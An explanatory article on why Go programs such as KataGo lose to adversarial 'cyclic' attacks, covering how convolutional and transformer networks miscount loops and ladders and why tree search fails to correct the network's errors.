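A little variety in the brick's position was therefore enough to produce broad improvement. Adding noise to the choice of moves could not have provided this variety, because players cannot move the brick. The researchers had to know to vary its position.

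### Penrose positions in chess

The physicist Roger Penrose composed a chess position in which Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's king and four pawns. White can still draw by keeping the king on light squares, because Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind pawns and all three bishops move on dark squares.

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) collected 53 positions of this kind, including two by Penrose, variations on them and other blocked positions. A position counted as solved if the program estimated the result correctly after a search of a million visits. A version of AlphaZero with a short training run solved about 4%. When half of its training games started from a collection of puzzles that included these positions, it solved 96%. The researchers never gave it the solutions, so it worked them out by playing.

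Part of the initial failure came from the short training run. A version trained for longer, without puzzles as starting positions, solved about 41% with the same amount of search. That was still far below what the short run achieved when it used puzzles as starting positions.

Zahavy and colleagues then trained the agent on 36 positions and tested it on 17 others. When they split the positions at random, so that variations of the same position appeared in both groups, the agent solved 88% of the test positions. When they held back one of the Penrose positions and all its variations for testing, it solved 12%. Training helped the agent solve variations of positions it had seen, but helped very little with another blocked position that a human player might recognise as the same idea.

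Random exploration became more useful once training games started close to the problem position, because the agent then had to find only a few unlikely moves by chance instead of a whole sequence. In a separate set of difficult puzzles that require several correct moves, starting games from the puzzles raised the share solved from 12% to 76%. Adding positions from partway through the solutions raised it to 88%, and sampling the first 15 moves of each game raised it to 94%.

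### Knowing which positions to include

KataGo's developers applied this approach to a network for 9 by 9 Go. According to KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, they started training games from a large collection of positions, including positions from human games and games between top programs, and blind spots that people had identified by hand. In some fast tests, the new network was up to 200 Elo points stronger on that board than KataGo's main networks. It became worse at 19 by 19 Go, and its developers still expect it to have different blind spots.

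The positions in these successful cases came from people, from other players or from mistakes that self-play had already exposed. KataGo's later training on loops also relied on prior knowledge, since its developers added those positions after an exploiter had revealed the weakness. Random variety within self-play cannot replace such knowledge when a weakness takes many unlikely moves to reach. Training an exploiter can, because the exploiter is rewarded for winning and no one has to describe the position in advance.

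## How Go networks misjudge loops of stones and ladders

According to Wu, the cyclic attack works because KataGo's network counts a group's liberties or eyes by passing running totals from stone to stone. When the stones form a loop, the totals come back around and the network counts the same liberties more than once.

### How information crosses the board

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which stores a list of numbers for every point on the board. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked stores 256 numbers per point, called channels. A typical layer computes a point's new numbers from the previous layer's numbers in the 3 by 3 square around it. Information therefore moves at most one point per layer, and the network needs many layers to compute a fact about the whole board.

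In the design Wu describes, the first layer covers a 5 by 5 square and the rest mostly come in blocks of two 3 by 3 layers. Opposite corners of the board are 18 diagonal steps apart, so information needs the first layer and eight blocks to travel between them. The attacked network has 40 blocks, more than enough. But each layer has its own parameters, so the network has to learn a rule such as "add the neighbour's total" separately in every layer that applies it.

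KataGo also has a shortcut, in which a few of its blocks take the average and the maximum of some channels over the whole board and feed the results back to every point. In Wu's tests, a network without this feature needed about 1.6 times as much training to reach the same strength. But an average over the board does not record which liberty belongs to which group, so the network still has to determine that by following connected stones.

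### Passing totals along a group

Wu's example of such a rule concerns a stone in the middle of a row, with one liberty to its north. The message arriving from the east says that there are three liberties on that side, and the message from the west says that there is one. The stone's own liberty brings the eastern total to four, which goes on to the west, and the western total to two, which goes on to the east. In general,

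message from A to B = liberties next to A + all messages into A except the one from B

The group's total at A is the number of liberties next to A plus all the messages into A, which comes to five in the example. Leaving out the message from B prevents a total from going straight back to where it came from.

In a group that branches without forming a loop, only one route connects any two stones, so each liberty's contribution reaches every stone once and stops at the ends of the branches. An empty point that touches two stones of the group would still count twice, but Wu's version corrects for this using only local information.

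A loop has no ends. Take a ring of 12 stones with four liberties, and credit each liberty to only one of the stones it touches. A message that travels round the ring in one direction picks up all four liberties on its first lap, and picks them up again on each later lap:

| Stones visited by the message | Total for a straight row of 12 | Total for a ring of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 24 | 4 (the message stopped at the end) | 8 |
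| 36 | 4 | 12 |

The rule against sending a total straight back does not help, because the total returns from the other side.

The 40 blocks contain 80 layers of 3 by 3 filters, so a message can travel at most twice around a 40-stone loop. If the network counts eyes in the same way, two laps could be enough for it to count one eye as two, and a group with two eyes is permanently alive.

#### What a correct count needs

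A conventional program would count a group's liberties, the distinct empty points next to it, by starting at one stone, moving to connected stones, and marking each stone and liberty along the way. It skips anything already marked, so it counts each of the ring's four liberties only once. Wu compares the network's supposed error to a common programming mistake, in which the code doesn't mark what it has visited and so works only until it meets a loop.

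Marking which points have already been counted takes more memory than keeping a running total. The total is one number, but the marks need up to 361 yes-or-no entries, and each message would have to carry its own set. Cutting the loop at one stone would need less memory, but the network would first have to detect the loop and choose one place to cut it.

Large loops are too rare in self-play to give the network much reason to learn either method, and a network that assumes they are alive is often right. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu points out that many natural loops are alive, partly because they can live with "false" eyes. An eye is false when the opponent can threaten some of the stones around it and force the player to fill it in. If those stones also connect the long way round a loop, the threat may not work, and two false eyes can be enough to live.

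### Liberties or eyes

The ring example uses literal liberties because they are easy to count, but the network probably tracks something less exact. Wu, commenting on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of the Go program Leela Zero, suggests that the network estimates how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of them an eye, and the opponent must make a connecting move before it can safely fill the other. Capturing the group then takes three moves, so in a fight it effectively has three liberties.

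In the same comments, Wu recommends that researchers look at eyes first. Overcounting eyes should produce a clear error, since groups with two or more eyes are almost always alive in the training games, whatever surrounds them. An inflated liberty count is less decisive, because a surrounded group with no eyes may be dead even if it has many liberties.

KataGo's inputs also suggest that the error involves eyes. They mark every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties, so the network doesn't have to count these small numbers itself. If the network were only overcounting liberties, these inputs should reveal the error once the loop was down to three liberties. A miscount of eyes could last longer, because a living group with two one-point eyes may also have exactly two liberties.

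### Evidence that the loop causes the error

#### Confidence before the capture

Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's estimate of its winning chances against the exploiter typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before KataGo lost the loop. In games that the exploiter won, KataGo's predictions were much less accurate than in self-play until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. The exploiter's own estimates were less confident and changed more gradually.

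We would expect recognition this late if the network evaluated the loop as permanently alive. It does not explain why the network would do so, and any sufficiently confident error about the group's safety could cause the same delay.

#### Changing a single stone

Wang and colleagues, like Wu, edited positions to break the loop, but they changed as little as possible. In a position from a real game, they changed the colour of one stone. This broke the loop and altered the score by at most one point, while the best moves and the status of every group stayed the same. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

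The team then compared the network's activations for four such pairs of positions. At layer 26, two of the 256 channels stood out:

| Pair of positions | Difference in the two channels |
|---|---|
| Hand-built position, loop doomed | Strong, across the whole board |
| Position from a real game, loop doomed | Strong, across the whole board |
| Position based on one of the exploiter's games, loop safe | Visible but fainter |
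| Loop already broken in both positions | Nothing unusual |

The last pair is a control. It shows that changing a stone affects these channels only if the change makes or breaks a loop.

The same channels also differed when the team gave one loop position to both the network under attack and a later one trained on loops. They compared nine versions of KataGo layer by layer and found that training on loops had changed little before about layer 11. The differences became pronounced around layer 16, and especially from layers 21 and 22.

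Layer 26 may therefore reflect the error without causing it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The two channels might only record which side is ahead. Breaking the loop changes KataGo's estimate of who is winning, so channels of that kind would also change across the whole board. They would change less when the loop was safe, and hardly at all in the control. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to alter the channels directly and see whether KataGo's judgement of the loop changed, which the team suggests as future work.

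#### Errors on groups without loops

Some of KataGo's errors fit this account less well. Partway through its training, the exploiter was already beating KataGo without search by luring it into building a large group with few liberties. In most cases, this group was not a loop. KataGo often lost it by filling one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, which let the exploiter capture everything on the next move.

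Passing totals would give the right count for a group without a loop, so something else must have gone wrong in these games. The exploiter had surrounded the group with single stones that KataGo could capture and with fights in which each side could keep recapturing. Both make it harder to judge how many moves a capture takes. Wu has a broader explanation that covers these cases. He thinks such networks learn layers of rules of thumb that nearly always work but fail in rare combinations of circumstances. He cites positions in which Leela Zero failed to detect that a large group was one move from capture.

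The exploiter sometimes succeeded even when one stone was missing from the loop. This is less of a problem for the hypothesis, because strong players treat two groups as connected if the opponent cannot stop them from joining, and a network that did the same would pass its totals across the gap.

### What researchers have read out of such networks

Wu said he was more than 70% confident that convolutional networks favour this kind of error and that loops are too rare to correct it, but he was less sure of the details. One reader objected that KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has internal liberties. Wu replied that it solves them only when there is no large loop.

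No one has yet identified the counting algorithm in KataGo's network. The evidence shows which positions cause the error and roughly where in the network the difference appears, but not which calculation produces it.

KataGo could also, in principle, compute a loop's true status and then override it, in which case its counting would not be at fault. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found a similar pattern in Leela, a chess program, by converting the activations in the middle layers of its policy network into move choices. In some puzzles the middle layers produced the winning move, but learned preferences for safe play overrode it and the network's final output was a different move. When the researchers suppressed these preferences, the network solved a majority of the puzzles it had lost in this way.

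*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) breaks a chess network's activations into separate features and uses statistical tests to check what each one responds to on the board. A similar analysis of KataGo could look for a feature that tracks eyes and test whether its activation grows as information goes round a loop of stones. Researchers would also need to know whether the groups they test can live. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) uses programs that can prove this for some problems.

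### Ladders

Ladders are a much more common pattern that is also hard for Go networks. A ladder begins when a group has one liberty left and its owner, the defender, adds a stone to escape, which gives the group two liberties. The attacker fills one, and the defender has to extend again, this time at a right angle. The same sequence then repeats one point further along the diagonal.

Neither side has much choice in a ladder, so the result depends on what the chase runs into. If it reaches the edge of the board or the attacker's stones, the defender loses the whole chain. If it reaches one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, the chain escapes and the attacker usually has a ruined position. A single stone on the far side of the board can therefore determine whether the first move is good or terrible.

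#### How slowly ELF OpenGo learned them

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero. An early version won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The team later trained a new version on about 20 million self-play games and tested it throughout training on 100 ladder positions.

Human beginners usually understand ladders after a few examples, but the Go program ELF OpenGo learned them slowly and unevenly through self-play. It got worse at them each time the team lowered the learning rate, and then recovered. It still made mistakes late in training, and increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits per move reduced them but did not eliminate them.

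Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and memorise particular situations instead. In a post about the project, Facebook AI Research (2019) suggests that each additional length of ladder probably requires more training. The program's 20 blocks were enough for information to cross the whole board, so limited reach cannot explain the failure.

#### A ladder detector inside Leela Zero

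Leela Zero was never given any information about ladders beyond the stones on the board, yet its network learned to judge simple ones. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* tested it on 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether there was a ladder breaker. The network typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

To find where the network makes this judgement, the researchers ran it on a board without a breaker and replaced some of its activations with those from a matching board that had one. Replacing a single channel in the first five blocks produced 79.9% of the full effect, and the next most influential channel produced 15.7%. The network had judged the ladder almost as soon as information from the breaker could reach the ladder.

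The positions varied in where the ladder started and where the breaker stood, so this result complicates the idea that networks only memorise ladders. But the detector is not fully general. Leela Zero uses separate mechanisms for the four directions a ladder can run in, even though rotating the board doesn't change the game. Five blocks also carry information only about ten points, so a longer ladder would need more processing in later layers.

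Wu's early experiments suggest that the training task matters as well as the architecture. When he trained small networks specifically to spot ladders, they easily learned to spot those within their reach. Networks trained to predict human moves did not learn to spot long ladders, even after he added a component designed to carry information along diagonals. He suspected that human players rarely start ladders that fail, which leaves the network few examples from which to learn how failing ladders differ from working ones.

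#### KataGo's hand-built input

Wu instead gave KataGo the results of a conventional routine that reads out the ladders on the board. Some inputs mark the stones that a ladder can capture in the current position, or could have captured one or two turns earlier. Another marks the moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. Without the ladder inputs, the liberty counts and a few other Go-specific aids, KataGo needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength.

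The ladder input has a drawback in rare positions where it is right to chase a ladder that fails, because the forcing moves help to kill another group on the far side of the board. Wu found that a program with the input was worse at finding these moves, since it put less effort into ladders that the input marked as failing. He accepted this because ordinary ladders are at least 100 times as common as these positions.

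Wang and colleagues note that a hand-built fix works only for weaknesses that developers know about, and only if the answer is easy to program. The moves in a ladder hardly branch, so a short routine can follow them to the end. Counting a loop's liberties exactly is also easy, but deciding whether the loop can survive may mean reading out a complicated fight.

### Do capable learners converge on natural concepts?

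The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that some concepts, such as "tree", fit the world so well that capable learners of very different kinds will arrive at them. Liberties look like a good candidate in Go because the rules are simple, captures depend on liberties, and every human player learns the idea. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay about the cyclic attack, therefore counts KataGo's failure as evidence against the hypothesis.

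The essay leaves open how serious the problem is. KataGo's concepts may be almost right, with one or two faults that training against exploiters could remove, or they may have so many errors that a new exploiter can always find another.

In the discussion that followed, one critic argued that a concept is hardly natural if a corrupted version is just as easy to learn. KataGo seems to have learned a concept that matches liberties in nearly all normal play but differs enough to make it lose games. Others thought KataGo had nearly learned the correct concept, but not robustly, and expected training against exploiters to bring it closer.

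Wu replied that there are two simple concepts here. The set of empty points next to a group is more elegant mathematically, but a sum passed from stone to stone is easier for this kind of network to compute. The two almost never differ in ordinary games, so a slight difference in how easy they are to learn can decide which one the network acquires. On this view, what counts as natural depends on the learner's architecture and data as well as on the game. That weakens the strong form of the hypothesis, in which the learner's design should hardly matter.

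The literal number of liberties may also be the wrong standard. If expert players rely on a vaguer sense of how long a group can survive, a network's concept could differ from the literal count and still be useful. But KataGo's judgement of loops is wrong by any standard that matters for winning.

Wu found the same misjudgement of loops in all four independently trained programs he tested. Because they had similar architectures and all learned by self-play, their agreement is weak evidence about learners in general. *Beyond the Board* reports a better test, in which a program with a different architecture also lost to cyclic attacks. That program was built on a vision transformer, which does not have to pass information from point to neighbouring point.

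## Whether convolutional networks are the cause

Convolution plays a large role in Wu's explanation of the cyclic attack. If passing information only between nearby points causes the error, a network that can connect distant points directly, such as a transformer, should judge loops correctly. But before anyone had tried a transformer in Go, Wu said that it might or might not do better.

The cyclic attack also works against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and several other strong programs. All of them use convolutional networks, or probably do, which gave reason to suspect convolution, but they also have self-play in common. Wang and colleagues' exploiter won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against either.

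The team first tried convolutional networks with larger filters, which carry information further in each layer, but the problem did not improve. However, these networks were trained on old KataGo games, so they could have learned KataGo's errors from the data. Testing whether convolution was the cause required a different kind of network, trained on games it generated itself.

### A Go program built on attention

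A vision transformer is a transformer applied to images or, in this case, to a Go board. It uses attention where a convolutional network uses filters. Each layer computes a weight for every pair of points from the numbers stored at both, then gives each point a weighted average of information from the whole board. Stones in opposite corners can therefore affect each other within a single layer.

Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer with a recipe similar to KataGo's, using only games that transformers had played against themselves. Training took 563 GPU-days. The transformer was slower to train than a convolutional program and weaker with the same computing budget per move, so it needed a lot of search to play well.

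*Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, gives the transformer's estimated rating at 32,768 visits as 3877, comparable to the strongest professionals. With twice as many visits, the transformer beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, and split two games with Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional.

The original exploiter won only 2.5% of games against this program at 512 visits per move, but the exploiter loses to amateurs and had never trained against a transformer. After further training against this program, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits per move. Pelrine also beat the program at that setting, using a cyclic attack without a computer's help.

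The trained exploiter tends to fill the board, leaving little open space. In one game, it marked out the centre at move 17 and built a group there. The transformer surrounded this group with a loop of stones, which it completed at move 248, and captured the stones inside at move 255. The exploiter then played inside the emptied space, and by move 283 the transformer could no longer save the loop.

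Distance alone cannot explain the failure, since the transformer also misjudged loops on boards as small as 11 by 11. The test shows that loops are a serious weakness of the transformer. However, the exploiter had already learned to attack loops before it played the transformer, and one trained from scratch might have found a weakness that was easier to exploit.

### What the transformer's losses rule out

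Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the weakness, and that the cause must be either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning in general. They consider self-play a likely candidate because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration, which could leave the network with a method of judging groups that fails on loops. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other architecture would solve the problem.

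One of the professional games offers a little more support for blaming self-play. Li won his first game after playing the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening that earlier Go programs were known to misplay. KataGo had trained on hand-built positions to correct this weakness, but the transformer had not, and it fell behind in the opening. Li agreed to avoid the pattern in the rematch, which the transformer won. A second known weakness seems to have reappeared in a network with a different architecture, although a single game is weak evidence.

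Part of Wu's hypothesis could still be right despite this result. Attention can move a group's running totals faster, but it does not stop a network from counting a loop's liberties twice.

Suppose each stone in a ring of 12 starts with a count of its own liberties. The first layer adds the next stone's count, so each total covers two stones. The second layer adds the total from two places along, which makes four, and the next three layers make it eight, 16 and 32. Because 32 is more than twice the length of the ring, each total then includes every liberty at least twice.

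Nobody has shown that the transformer counts this way. The example shows only that a network with global attention can make the same mistake, because it still has to keep track of which stones it has already counted. The transformer's losses are therefore strong evidence that the error doesn't require local filters, but much weaker evidence against double counting as the cause.

### A hybrid network trained on human games

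Another experiment suggests that architecture does matter. Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, introduced ResTNet, which alternates between convolutional and transformer blocks. The transformer blocks have a separate entry for every point on the board, so the network keeps exact positions when it switches between the two.

For full-size Go, researchers compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with a hybrid of seven convolutional and three transformer blocks. To save compute, they trained both on a million games between strong human players on the Go server Tygem instead of using self-play.

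#### The loop test

Ju and colleagues took 24 games in which Wang and colleagues' exploiter had attacked KataGo's loops of stones. They first had each network predict who would own each point at the end of the game. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid, on a scale where a confident but wrong prediction has an error of 4.

They then had each network play against the original exploiter from 24 openings taken from these games, each of which already contained a loop. Each network played 30 games per opening, for a total of 720. The convolutional network lost to the attack in 70.44% of its games and the hybrid in 23.91%. The hybrid did better from every opening, though its loss rate ranged from zero to 50% depending on the opening.

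The hybrid was also stronger in general, but not by nearly enough to explain this difference. It won 60.9% of games against four KataGo networks, while the convolutional network won 53.6%, which gives the hybrid an advantage of roughly 50 Elo points. By the same conversion, its improvement against the exploiter is about 350 points. Since both networks learned from the same games, the architecture must have affected how well they handled loops.

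The hybrid's test was easier than the vision transformer's, because nobody trained the exploiter further against the hybrid. Further training raised the exploiter's win rate against the vision transformer from 2.5% to 78%, even though the transformer was also using far more search. An attacker trained against the hybrid could well win much more than 23.91% of its games.

The convolutional network had never trained by self-play, yet it still lost most of its games from these openings. This is evidence against self-play alone causing the weakness. Loops are rare in both human and self-play games, so training on either gives a network few chances to learn about them.

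Ju and colleagues suggest that training the hybrid by self-play could reduce its losses further. Tseng and colleagues' explanation gives less reason to expect this, because a self-play opponent would share the hybrid's remaining errors. Neither team has tested whether self-play training would help the hybrid.

#### The ladder test

The hybrid also did better on ladders, the forced chases that ELF OpenGo learned slowly. Ju and colleagues froze both networks and trained a small additional output on each to predict whether the chased stones would escape. Because of the freezing, the new outputs could use only information the networks already contained.

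Accuracy on 166,500 test positions, half of them escapes, was 59.15% with the convolutional network and 80.01% with the hybrid. Uncertain predictions counted as wrong, so a network that was often uncertain could score low even if it rarely chose the wrong side.

Ladders and loops depend on relationships that can stretch across the board, and attention seems to help with both. Depth can matter for the same reason. KataGo's *Extra Networks* warns that one network, with only six blocks, has too few layers to take in the whole board at once. It may therefore be unusually weak when very large groups are fighting for survival.

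Using more attention does not always make a network stronger, however. On a 9 by 9 board, Ju and colleagues trained several six-block networks by self-play and tested them against KataGo networks with equal thinking time. The best hybrid won 60.8% of its games, the purely convolutional network 54.6%, and the pure transformer 39.85%. They did not test these networks on loops.

### Nim and parity

If deep learning in general is the cause, similar failures should appear in games without loops or liberties. Zhou and Riis argue that AlphaZero-style agents learn some such games poorly. One is Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of stones from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last stone wins.

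The correct strategy is short. Write the size of each pile in binary. The player to move is losing exactly when every column contains an even number of ones. Piles of one, four and five are an example:

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three counts are even, so the player to move loses against correct play. Changing the size of any one pile makes at least one count odd, and the position becomes a win.

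Parity, meaning whether a count is even or odd, is hard to learn piece by piece. Suppose there are three piles, each equally likely to hold zero to seven stones, and one pile is hidden. Whatever the other two contain, exactly one of the hidden pile's eight possible sizes makes the position a loss. Seeing the other two piles therefore doesn't help predict who is winning, so a rule that uses only some of the piles doesn't help a network.

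Switching to a transformer might not help. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, cite earlier work showing that transformers favour functions whose output seldom changes when a small part of the input does. Transformers might therefore struggle to learn which player is winning in Nim, where a change to any pile can change the winner.

Nim shows that AlphaZero-style training can fail for reasons unrelated to convolution, but it doesn't explain why KataGo fails on loops in particular. No partial rule works in Nim, so the agent has nothing to build on. A Go agent, however, can become very strong while keeping a rule that is wrong about loops, because that rule can be right about nearly every other group.

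### A language model that misjudges groups

Chen and colleagues studied LoGos, a transformer that did not learn Go in the AlphaZero style. It is a seven-billion-parameter language model that recommends moves and explains them in words. Its developers trained it on expert Go knowledge and then with reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues trained it further on human commentary, with added labels for Go terms and KataGo's estimates of the chance of winning. They do not mention self-play at any stage of training.

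Researchers tested whether the model could recognise atari, a move that leaves an opposing group with one liberty. They built 1,000 pairs of positions that differed only in the location of one stone, so that a certain move gave atari in one position but not the other. The model was right about both positions in only 14.6% of pairs. In 58.1%, it labelled the move as atari both times.

It also did worse when the threatened group was larger:

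| Stones in the group | Positions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 912 | 69.8% |
| 3 | 322 | 64.9% |
| 4 | 109 | 63.3% |
| 5 or more | 119 | 58.0% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have trouble identifying larger groups and tracking their liberties. If so, that kind of difficulty can arise without convolution or self-play. But the evidence comes from a single model, and its basic errors are quite unlike KataGo's. KataGo handles ordinary groups of five stones very well but fails on large loops, which this study did not test.

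### KataGo's switch to transformers

KataGo has since adopted transformers. Large networks announced on its training site in April 2026 still used the older design. A version released in mid-2026 added transformers, which are generally much stronger for the same amount of computation, according to the release notes. By 15 September, training with the new models appeared fast and healthy, according to an update on KataGo's site.

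AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, switched to the strongest of these networks soon after their release. It reports stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. The company is describing its own product and does not mention loops.

There seems to be no published test of the new networks on loop positions. Even a good result would be hard to attribute to the architecture, because KataGo's developers had been adding loops to its training games since December 2022. To isolate the architecture's effect, researchers would have to train a convolutional network on the same games and train a separate exploiter against each network.

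### How architecture and training could act together

The main results on loops come from quite different tests:

| Network | Training games | Exploiter | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo (convolutional) | Self-play | Trained against KataGo | 97.3% |
| Vision transformer | Self-play | Original, with no further training | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | Self-play | Trained further against the transformer | 78% |
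| Ju and colleagues' convolutional network | Human games | Original, starting from loops | 70.44% |
| Ju and colleagues' hybrid | Human games | Original, starting from loops | 23.91% |

Only the last two rows compare architectures under the same conditions, and they show a large effect. No two rows isolate the effect of self-play, which would require two networks of the same design, one trained on human games and the other on games against itself, each attacked by an equally well-trained exploiter.

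An explanation that combines architecture and training games fits all five rows. The architecture influences which rule for judging groups is easiest to learn, and the training games determine whether that rule's mistakes cause enough losses to be corrected. Attention may make a better rule easier to find, which would explain the hybrid's advantage, but loops are rare, so training still does little to push either kind of network toward that rule.

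Self-play could still make the blind spot worse than training on human games does. Strong human players usually know when a loop is in danger, so the few loops in their games tend to end with the right result. In self-play, both sides can overlook the danger, and the value head learns from the wrong result. This is plausible, but none of the experiments measures it.

The two causes might reinforce each other when an agent trains against exploiters. Suppose a network cannot easily learn a general rule about loops but can learn to defend them in one corner. An exploiter could move its attack to another corner, and the network might forget the first defence while learning the second. The agent would then keep cycling between defences, although a general rule would have ended the cycle.

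The combined explanation can fit many results, so it needs tests that it could fail. If a deeper transformer trained on ordinary self-play defended loops against new exploiters, architecture would matter more than the combined explanation suggests, because the rarity of loops in training would not have prevented the defence. If networks of every design kept failing on new kinds of loop after training on a large and varied set of them, rarity could not be the main problem, and the more likely cause would be how such networks generalise.

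## Why tree search does not correct what the network gets wrong

Tree search is prone to the network's mistakes because it uses the network both to choose which continuations to examine and to evaluate nearly all of them. Search can still win the game if it catches in time that the network has misjudged a loop of stones, but KataGo lost its loops even though it examined thousands of continuations before each move.

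### Where the network enters the search

AlphaZero's search formula is known as PUCT. In slightly simpler notation than before, the search takes the move with the highest total of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the move's average value so far, *P* is the probability the policy head assigns to it, *N* is the number of visits to the position, *n* is the number of visits through the move, and *c* is a constant.

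When a visit reaches a new position, the search runs the network on it once (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023, *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*). The policy head supplies a *P* for every legal move there, which guides later visits. The value head's estimate enters the *Q* of every move on the path to that position. If the game is already over, the search uses the actual result instead.

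The policy head controls the breadth of the tree, as *Reinforcement Learning* puts it, and the value head controls its depth, because the search uses the value head's estimates instead of playing the game to the end.

Except where the search reaches the end of a game, *Q* is an average of value-head estimates. Averaging reduces random errors. If 800 estimates have independent errors of about 0.2 each, their average is off by about 0.007. But if the same doomed loop is on the board in all 800 positions, and the value head overrates each position by 0.9, the average is also 0.9 too high.

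### A saving move that comes too late

A move that the search hasn't tried yet has no *Q*. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo and Leela Zero give it a provisional value:

average value of the position − β × √(total *P* of the moves already tried)

where β is a constant. Once the search has tried the moves that the policy head favours, their probabilities add up to nearly 1, so every other move starts about β below the average.

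Suppose this leaves a move that would save the game 0.3 behind the best alternative. Let *c* be 1.5 and let the policy head give the move a probability of 0.0001. The alternative's own bonus is negligible after many visits, so the search first tries the saving move when

1.5 × 0.0001 × √*N* ≥ 0.3

This requires √*N* to reach 2,000, which takes four million visits. If the probability were 100 times larger, at 0.01, the search would have tried the move after 400 visits, one ten-thousandth as many.

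These visits must also go to the position where the move is available. If that position is further down the tree and receives 1% of all visits, the whole search needs 400 million visits.

### Why trying the move may not help

If the value head rates the saving move highly, the move's *Q* rises above the others and the search soon concentrates on it. But if the value head also rates the positions that follow 0.3 below the alternative, the search rarely returns to the move. The exploration bonus halves after the first visit, so the second visit comes only after 16 million total visits and the third after 36 million. After 100 million, the search has visited the move five times, too few to follow a complicated fight.

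In loop positions, the search may also overrate moves that don't defend the loop. Suppose Black must defend a loop immediately, but the value head rates the loop as safe whatever Black does. Defending then looks like a wasted turn. To discover the danger, Black's search has to find White's capturing sequence after each of the other moves, using a network that may rate the loop as safe until just before the capture.

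Whether the search finds a capture therefore depends heavily on how many moves away it is. Suppose that at each move, a tenth of the remaining visits follow the capturing sequence. In a search of ten million visits, 10,000 would reach the end of a three-move sequence, but an average of only 0.1 would reach the end of an eight-move sequence. Real searches divide their visits less evenly and redirect many of them after finding a capture, but at least one visit must reach the capture first.

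### How the error gets back into the network

The policy head trains on the share of visits each move gets in the search. In an 800-visit search, the smallest share above zero is 1/800, or 0.00125. A saving move that gets no visits has a share of zero, so training lowers its already tiny probability and makes the next search even less likely to visit it.

Trudeau and Bowling note that search improves the policy as long as the value estimates are accurate enough under the current policy. Games in which neither side finds the capture do not correct those estimates, as with White's neglected attack in the earlier example.

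Search can also hide errors from developers who judge an agent only by its play. Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, where they could check its estimates in every legal position. It quickly learned to play perfectly, yet the value head confidently predicted a loss in some winning positions. Its errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited. In some positions the policy head favoured a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. The training objective scores the two heads separately, so it does not require them to agree.

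In tic-tac-toe, the network's errors do little harm because a search can reach the end of the game within nine moves and use the actual result, but a search from the middle of a Go game usually cannot reach the end.

Grupen and colleagues tried to correct the value head itself. During training, their agent sometimes chose moves by the value head's estimates of the positions one move ahead instead of the search's visit counts. They also added rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copies of positions, choosing the copy whose estimated value differed most from the original's. These changes reduced the average value error by up to 55% and the disagreement between the policy and value heads by up to 76% across three small solved games. Grupen and colleagues suggest that such inconsistencies may underlie failures like KataGo's, but experiments on small games cannot establish that.

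### Adding stones that should not matter

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested how much search KataGo needs to recover from a misleading position. They took positions from recorded games, added one or two stones that made almost no difference to who was winning, and checked whether KataGo still chose a good move.

A stronger setting of KataGo, with 800 visits per move, evaluated the positions and moves. An added stone counted as meaningless if it changed the estimated winning chance by no more than ten percentage points. KataGo's new move counted as a serious mistake if it lowered that chance by at least 50 points. The attack succeeded on a game if it produced such a mistake in at least one of the game's positions.

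The results for 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games were:

| KataGo's visits | Wrong move after one added stone | Wrong move after one or two added stones | Wrong estimate of the winner after one or two added stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network only) | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

KataGo's choice of move was slightly easier to attack by adding one stone when it searched with five or ten visits than when it used the network without search. It became considerably more resistant only between 25 and 50 visits. In one position, Black could kill a large white group, but two added stones led KataGo to rescue four unimportant stones instead. The policy head gave the killing move so little probability that KataGo still had not discovered its value after 50 visits.

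KataGo relied too heavily on the last move played. One correction was to average the policy head's output over two versions of the same position that presented the recent moves in different orders. Without any search, this reduced the attack's success rate from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with one or two. Correcting how the network used its input helped more than running a 25-visit search.

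Three amateur players checked a sample of the examples. They could confirm every wrong move the networks chose without search, but only 70% of those chosen with search. Search had eliminated many obvious blunders, and the remaining mistakes were harder for people to recognise.

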